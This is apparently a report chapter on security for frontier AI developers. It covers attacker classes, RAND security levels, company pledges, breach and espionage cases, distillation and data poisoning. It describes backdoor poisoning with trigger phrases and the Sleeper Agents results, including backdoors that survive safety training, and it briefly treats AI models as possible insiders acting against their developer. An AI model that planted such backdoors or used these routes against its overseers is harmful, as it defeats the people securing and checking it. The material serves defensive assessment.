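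Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also argue that current rules leave Europeans unprotected because they don't cover research and testing. The Commission rejects the claim. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase itself but could act once an escaped model affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

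The Act's text partly supports both readings. Recital 97 ties model developers' duties to the moment a model is placed on the market, which supports Scannell. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports the Commission. Scannell's reading follows the exclusion in Article 2(8) more closely, and recitals cannot override an article. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around market release, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

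The Act may apply more readily to routine internal use than to testing. A system can go into service when its developer supplies it for its own use in the EU, so a model that helps staff with everyday work has arguably left the testing phase. A developer might try to rely on a separate exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission has acknowledged that guidance is needed on both exclusions and promised to prioritise it.

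The dispute matters most for models that are never released. If a developer releases a model, it must have dealt with the risks by then, and any credible assessment would have to include a break-in during testing. If it keeps the model in-house or abandons it after an incident, the Commission's powers may depend on whether the harm reached the EU market. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November 2026, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

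## Which attackers to plan for and how much protection to aim at

Once a developer knows what it has to protect and for how long, it must decide which attackers to protect it from. Defences that would stop a lone hacker might barely slow an intelligence agency, so a developer that plans only for weaker attackers can carry out every measure in its plan and still have its model stolen. Under Measure 6.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer records its decision as a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its security mitigations should stop.

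### The minimum in the Code

Every Security Goal must cover both outside attackers and insiders. The Code defines the outside attackers, or "non-state external threats", as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, such as servers that hide where an attack comes from, but no access to the developer's systems.

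The Code's insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have joined the company, as well as AI models and accidental leaks. The Code doesn't specify a budget or skill level for insiders, so the developer has to decide how determined an insider to plan for. An engineer who copies files on impulse before resigning is much easier to stop than one who works for a foreign intelligence service and has months to prepare.

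The list does not name governments, which are covered only by "other expected threat actors", so each developer decides whether it expects a state to attack. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no government wants it. The Code also requires the security goal to reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models, and requires enough security to keep the risks from theft acceptable. If theft by a state would create an unacceptable risk, a goal that omits states is inadequate even if the developer fully meets it. But the developer makes the first judgement of that risk, so two companies with similar models could reach different answers.

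### Five classes of attacker

The Code's figures closely match one of five attacker classes that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full definitions. "OC" stands for operational capacity, and the budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Resources at the start |
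|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
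| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can run operations in several classes. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it scans thousands of companies for an easy way in, and as OC3 when it spends months on a single target. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer could therefore be a likely target for a state's standard operations even if it is not among the state's few top priorities.

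RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though some of the measures differ. Insiders have much less money and skill than crime syndicates, but their access makes up for it.

The budgets can make state attacks look more expensive than they are. Governments can reuse hacking tools they already own, and RAND warns that a government's next operation may cost far less than a price list for the tools would suggest. An assessor should be wary of the argument that a model worth $50 million is safe because stealing it would cost $100 million.

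### What each security level demands

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a developer that plans only for criminals may be unprotected against these methods.

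| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, access controls, software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
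| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during processing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Storage on a completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, tight limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of good practice that any careful company might follow. SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL4 upwards, the developer stops relying on software alone at critical points and accepts much greater losses of convenience and productivity. At SL5, the developer also needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence.

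A security level describes what a system can probably withstand. An SL4 system should defeat "most" standard state operations, and the SL5 definition requires only a plausible claim of protection. The risk of theft therefore grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an SL4 system defeats nine in ten such operations, and states aim five at it while it holds a valuable model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 41 per cent.

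The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also considered a model insecure unless the developer cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The higher levels are thus a reasonable basis for planning, but weak evidence that a particular set of measures would stop a state.

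The attackers that the Code sets as a minimum correspond roughly to OC3, but a developer that follows the Code has not necessarily reached SL3. The Code has its own list of measures and allows alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It does not include SL3's requirement for two independent layers of security. But it calls for encryption during processing "as appropriate", a measure that RAND introduces only at SL4. A developer that claims SL3 in its Model Report should compare its protections with both lists.

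### Separate levels for methods and tampering

RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who reveal too much at conferences or social events. Even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and misconfigured systems.

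The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication and have them work in shielded, separate facilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That could be sensible if the insights will soon become public, but it is much less sensible if a rival state has plenty of chips and lacks only the method.

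Tampering also needs its own protection target. A saboteur can give a model a hidden loyalty without removing any weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not help. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes integrity protections matched to SL4 and SL5, and recommends that NIST develop voluntary security standards for AI developers. A Security Goal with a single level for the whole company could hide these differences, so it would be more useful to name the attackers separately for theft of the weights, theft of methods, and sabotage.

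### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI companies at SL2 to SL3 and suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which SL2 rules out.

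The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to do so.

The draft concentrates on preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings, getting suitable chips and setting up staff vetting. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and on a network isolated from the outside world. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would make it hard to copy the weights out even if other defences failed, and larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. The limit could rule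 out training one model across distant data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.

More money would not settle all the open questions. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. They also doubt that current methods can detect malicious training data from a skilled attacker. Today's AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and manufacturers need years to add them. The draft contains no measures aimed specifically at AI models that act against their developer, although many defences against states would also restrain such models. A developer following the Code would need to add those measures itself.

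A newer study, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), seems more optimistic, concluding that developers could build SL5 data centres with proven technology today. These would only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so they would suit a government department or an emergency service much better than a public chatbot or a research team that changes its code every day. The study offers a design and recommends prototypes, but it does not yet show that such a data centre would withstand an attack by a state.

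In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government build small pilot sites first and own the full-scale ones. Most companies could not afford that sum, but it is more manageable for the industry as a whole. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes operators planning hundreds of billions in annual investment, mostly for AI data centres. IAPS also argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to achieve it. Each large site built without that security therefore makes SL5 more expensive to reach later.

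### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind ties RAND's levels to its capability thresholds. Its September 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Nevo criticised the SL2 recommendation in an earlier version because SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. SL2 is also below the minimum in the Code, which Google has signed, so Google would need stronger protection for any model that the security commitment covers.

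xAI and Meta did not use the five levels in their 2025 frameworks. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which is close to the Code's outside attacker, but it gave little detail about how it would do so. Meta promised to limit access to high-risk models and protect them from hacking. For its most dangerous category, it promised this only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. With that qualification, Meta could keep its promise and still have protection too weak for the model.

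Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that singled out the company. It reserved protection against states for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February 2026 replacement relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Outsiders can still compare the roadmaps with what Anthropic achieves, but a missed security target no longer stops development by itself.

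OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and neither is tied to a RAND security level. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Nevo objected that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

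On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The pause shows that a company will sometimes let security requirements delay its most valuable project. Without a named class of attacker, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the new controls would stop a state or only a criminal group.

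### Whether to require protection against states now

No regulator could sensibly demand SL5 for every leading model today, because nobody has shown how to train and sell such a model at that level of security. The practical dispute is whether developers should be required to meet SL4 now, and whether they should be required to start preparing for SL5.

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a state might catch up on years of work by stealing a model from a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for such companies. Supporters also argue that preparation takes so long that a developer who waits for clear evidence of danger will be too late. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading laboratories as far from ready for high-priority attacks by hostile states, and warns that moving supply chains to the United States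 would take years.

Attackers have better tools too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants struggled even with AI assistance, and its benefit was not statistically significant.

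This finding is a problem for any standard that measures attackers by headcount and budget. The Code's outside attackers are ten professionals with EUR 1 million, but such a team will be able to do more as its tools improve. A developer could meet the same written goal for three years while its real protection declined. However, the finding is about novices, and does not show that a criminal gang can now match an intelligence agency, which also has spies, legal powers and access to communications networks. It is a stronger reason to retest SL3 protections regularly than to move every developer to SL4.

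Opponents of an immediate requirement argue that researchers who need several approvals to run an experiment will run fewer experiments, and that some may leave for a company with looser rules. Nevo, who favours much stronger security, concedes that a company which invests heavily on its own is at a disadvantage. The company also bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has less reason than society to pay for prevention. And if the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, even the most expensive protection would do little against a top-priority operation.

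One company's efforts may also achieve little if others do not follow. Suppose three companies have similar models and only one moves to SL4. A state can steal from either of the other two, so the careful company has slowed its own research without making the world much safer. This argument is weaker when the careful company is well ahead, because there is no equally good model to steal elsewhere. It also supports common rules more than it supports leaving security to each company, because a company falls behind less when the same requirements slow its competitors.

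Common rules would need more than a written standard. RAND studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and identified four essential elements: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The EU has an AI Office and can impose fines, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a required level of protection against state attackers. Regulators could begin by requiring developers to explain in their Security Goals which state operations they expect and which they have decided not to defend against. This would take little effort and would show how much the companies' plans differ.

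Nevo and the task force would have developers and governments start planning secure buildings, working with chip manufacturers and developing staff vetting now, but impose the full restrictions on researchers only when a model justifies them. This seems the strongest position, since it deals with the long delays and avoids most of the immediate loss of productivity. Someone must still decide when to impose the restrictions. If a developer waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability, it could hold the weights for up to six months under protections it already considers too weak, unless it stops work in the meantime. It should therefore act on an earlier warning sign, such as a capability its models are likely to reach at least six months before the dangerous one.

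## Theft, sabotage and espionage against the developer

After deciding which attackers to stop, a developer has to work out how they might get in. A spy who cannot break through the company's own defences might get in through a supplier's software or by applying for a job. Assessors consider each route separately because a measure that closes one often leaves the others open.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

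RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors in practice, though RAND's examples come mostly from outside the AI industry.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to make a computer carry out commands |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Steals or guesses a login, or tricks someone into giving it away |
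| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploits a weakness in the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a poorly guarded copy of the data or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks the software that runs models, or copies a model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches machines that are cut off from the internet |
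| Physical access | 7 | Enters a building, plants a device or takes a site by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Gets in through a product, shared code or a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or recruits staff, or places a candidate in a job |

The experts' feasibility scores reflect the chance that a single operation could successfully use an attack route against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation succeeds if it gets closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. Assessors should adjust the scores to their own case, because a well-defended developer is harder to attack than the company RAND assumed, though it may also face more attempts.

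The experts mostly agreed about hacking, stolen logins and the abilities of weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, recruited insiders and what states can do. RAND also suggests that the scores may be too low, because most state attacks never become public, attackers keep inventing methods, and some tools are cheaper than many specialists realise. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

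Strong protection in one category does not make up for weak protection in another. If each of the nine categories gives attackers an independent 2 per cent chance a year of stealing the weights, the annual chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. A developer that spent its whole budget on eliminating the risk in one category would lower this only to about 15 per cent, while halving the risk in every category would lower it to about 9 per cent.

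Training methods can leak in even more ways, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44. Stealing these methods can save a rival a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival without the last two years of methods would need about eight times as much computing power to get the same result.

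### Network intrusion and stolen credentials

In a network intrusion, an attacker exploits a software flaw to run commands on the developer's machines. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical flaws reported over a decade, many of which could let a stranger take control of a system. Updates fix most known flaws, but not a "zero-day", which the software's maker has not yet discovered or repaired.

Even companies that take security very seriously have suffered intrusions. Attackers infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which sells security software. In Operation Aurora, a campaign that became public in 2010, attackers used deceptive messages to get at the trade secrets of Google and other US companies. According to a press report that RAND cites, the attackers could also have altered source code. A developer that discovers a theft should therefore also check whether the thieves changed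 anything.

An attacker with a stolen login can pass for a member of staff. The security company Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers did this to OpenAI in July 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. They used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights or all of its code. It thanked the researchers and took steps to make similar attacks less likely.

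A list of sensitive systems at OpenAI could easily omit staff accounts on ChatGPT, the company's own product. An assessor should include every account an employee uses for work and consider what someone who took it over could access.

An outsider also broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said that the intruder reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but staff discussed the model there. An attacker who takes over any one employee's account can read everything that is open to all employees.

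### Suppliers and shared tools

Like most large companies, AI developers buy software for sales, recruitment and messaging, and connect it to their own systems. Each connection gives the supplier's product some access to those systems, so an attacker can use a flaw in the product to get into them. Similarly, if an attacker alters a free software library that a developer uses in training, the developer may install the altered code with its next update.

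In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral said it had reached Anthropic's internal data through third-party business software. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. Its researchers tried for several days to get in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

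The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. They also reached contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' messages, the models' answers, source code or weights, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed the Washington Post's account of Cathedral's report. There was no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed them, and it informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

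The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each company has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers.

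By Anthropic's account, the weights stayed out of reach, which suggests that the barriers around them worked or that nobody tested them. But messages about unreleased models can reveal methods, and a spy would not have reported the flaws. Monitoring that detects "some" of an intruder's activity may be too slow to protect text, which takes seconds to copy. An assessor should ask suppliers about their security and work out what each supplier's product could reach if an attacker controlled it.

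### Insiders

Employees, contractors and partners already have some of the access that outsiders would have to steal, so they can use many of the 38 attack routes RAND identified, not only those that involve bribery or recruitment. AI agents working on the developer's systems may have similar access.

RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer, because Meta had shared its model with approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. An assessor who examines only the developer's own servers would miss this route.

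Theft by an insider can also go on for months. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information on Google's AI technology to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice. During those months he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him, because documents are too small to exceed it. A developer would be more likely to catch such a thief by watching for unusual copying to private accounts and asking staff to declare outside business interests.

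### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

An insider may also eavesdrop on senior staff. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI believed it had been there for about two days. Cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, where he had no authority to attend meetings.

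Prosecutors say that executives met government officials in the same room at around that time. They also say that the engineer's phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He had allegedly been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He was due to fly there three days after his arrest. A judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

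These are allegations, and a bail ruling does not determine guilt. Contact with a royal who wanted to hire him would not show that the Saudi government had ordered the recording. According to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The possible loss is whatever people said in the room while the recorder was running, and the encryption makes it harder to establish what that was.

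The case would matter to assessors even if a jury acquitted the defendant, because somebody put a recorder in the room. RAND's level SL3 includes routine searches for unauthorised devices, but as part of the physical security around the model weights, so a developer could follow it and never search a boardroom. Assessors should therefore treat conversations as an asset and ask where the most sensitive ones take place.

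According to a court filing, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool provided to OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. A tool that searches everything an employee is permitted to read lets someone with broad permissions find documents without knowing where to look. The tool's records could also help investigators if the company keeps them and someone reviews them.

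### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns, including with top executives and the board, since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

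Their most concrete complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the "sandboxes", or closed-off environments, in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed such tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security flaws.

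OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls and now reviews internal tools regularly. It described itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

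OpenAI's reply mostly concerns where it keeps its most sensitive work and what it does now, so it does not answer much of the anonymous former employees' complaint about earlier years. Those employees may have grievances, and people who lost an argument about security tend to remember the times they were right. However, Hacktron's access to the same code store in July also supports the complaint, and that evidence does not come from former staff. Assessors should record internal warnings, along with who answered them and how. A warning that several employees repeat for years is evidence about a company's defences, and collecting it costs far less than hiring testers.

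### Physical access to offices and data centres

The seven physical attack routes that RAND identifies range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Someone with direct access to a machine can sometimes get round protections that would stop a remote attacker. The assessment also has to cover machines outside the developer's own buildings, such as servers in a partner's data centre or an engineer's laptop at home.

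The risk also depends on the country where the weights are stored. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to copy the weights in secret, but it warned that protecting them is much harder where the local intelligence services are known to conduct cyber or physical operations within the country. Fences and guards offer little protection against a government that can send in its own police. A developer that places weights in a data centre abroad should therefore list the host government among its possible attackers, even if relations are good.

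Some attackers want to cause damage and have no interest in the model. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then went to the company's headquarters. According to the US Department of Justice, he tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly told security guards who approached him that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The accounts do not describe him getting past the doors. Here too, prosecutors still have to prove the charges.

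A violent attacker with no technical skill and little money would fall into the weakest of RAND's five classes. Yet RAND's list does not include personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material until SL5, the level meant for the strongest states. That placement makes sense for a study of weight theft, because few thieves other than states would threaten an executive to get a model, but it would be a poor guide to staff safety. Assessors need a separate entry for violence and sabotage that counts people and working machines as the assets.

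### Copying a model through its public service

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without entering the developer's buildings or network. In distillation, the rival sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival never sees the original weights, and its model usually remains somewhat weaker. Developers routinely use the same technique on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

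A rival can collect a model's answers for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to train a leading model from scratch. One million answers averaging 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. If the rival spread the questions over 1,000 accounts and 50 days, each account would send only 20 a day, which looks like ordinary use. The developer would have to notice that the accounts belonged together, for instance because they were paid for in the same way or sent similar questions.

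In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six AI firms based in China had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns to extract abilities from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies may well have evidence that the companies lack, but they serve a government that is competing with China over AI, and no court has tested the claim. The claim also doesn't establish how much of the Chinese firms' progress came from distillation and how much from their own work.

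A model's hidden reasoning trace can be much more useful for distillation than its final answer, because the trace shows how the model reached that answer, which for a mathematics problem may be a single number. In October 2026, security researchers at Xint said that a flaw in OpenAI's service had let them move reasoning traces from one model to another (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). The flaw was in "compaction", a process that shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Xint said the flaw could have made distilling a rival model cheaper. The newsletter thezvi lists a distillation flaw in OpenAI's service, apparently this one, as fixed.

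The researchers showed that this was possible, but not that a rival had done it. Their work shows that a convenience feature can expose an asset that the developer protects carefully elsewhere. Any feature that stores, shortens or transfers a conversation handles everything in it, including the parts that users are not supposed to see.

### Security breach, broken contract or competition

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may not belong in a security assessment. Companies have long bought rivals' products to study them. The rival pays for every answer and receives only text that the developer chose to sell. US trade secret law does not generally treat reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product as theft. AI developers are also poorly placed to complain, because they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

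Developers have a stronger argument under their contracts with customers. The terms of the leading services generally forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. If a customer does so, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. These remedies are little help against a foreign company that signed up under false names, but a breach is not necessarily a cyberattack just because the contract is hard to enforce.

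Distillation goes beyond ordinary paid use when it relies on deception or a technical flaw. Stolen accounts, false identities or a way round a regional block give someone access that the developer refused, and extracting hidden reasoning traces gives them data that was not for sale. RAND's broader study includes distillation among its 38 attack routes because it covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act mentions model theft and unauthorised access but not distillation, so a developer could reasonably argue that paid, openly identified use falls outside its cybersecurity duty.

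The legal label matters less for systemic risk than what the copy can do. If a rival copies the ability to write polite emails, the developer loses money but the public is no worse off. If the rival copies the ability to find software flaws, the new model may help attackers and have none of the original's filters. Refusals offer some protection, because a model that refuses to answer dangerous questions gives the rival few dangerous answers to train on. But general programming skill, which is useful for hacking, may still carry over.

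A developer should assess the risk of distillation separately for each of its model's abilities. If an ability would count as a systemic risk in the wrong hands, the developer should treat large-scale copying of it as a security matter, even when the customer has paid and given a real name. It can leave the copying of other abilities to its lawyers and sales staff, unless someone has used a stolen account or a technical flaw to do it.

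### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A saboteur may prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something the developer did not intend. The attacker can aim for a general effect, such as worse answers on one subject, or for a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a hidden trigger, such as a particular word or situation, appears in the input. The model might then write insecure code, answer requests it should refuse, or favour the saboteur's interests. RAND left data poisoning out of its list of 38 routes for stealing weights because it rarely helps with theft, so a developer that relies on that list alone will miss it.

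Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, so poisoning larger models, which train on more text, would require more documents. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

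One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents. In a smaller set of experiments that added the poison during later training of an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share.

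The study undermines the argument that the training data is too large for anyone outside the company to influence, but it does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading commercial model. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and the study left open whether the pattern would hold for much larger models. The tests used gibberish output because it is harmless and easy to measure. A subtler behaviour, such as inserting a security flaw only into a bank's software, may need more examples. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken the effect.

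Earlier work suggests that backdoors can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could make it better at recognising its real trigger, which would hide the behaviour from testers. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training, their results apply more to a saboteur inside the company than to an outsider who edits a website.

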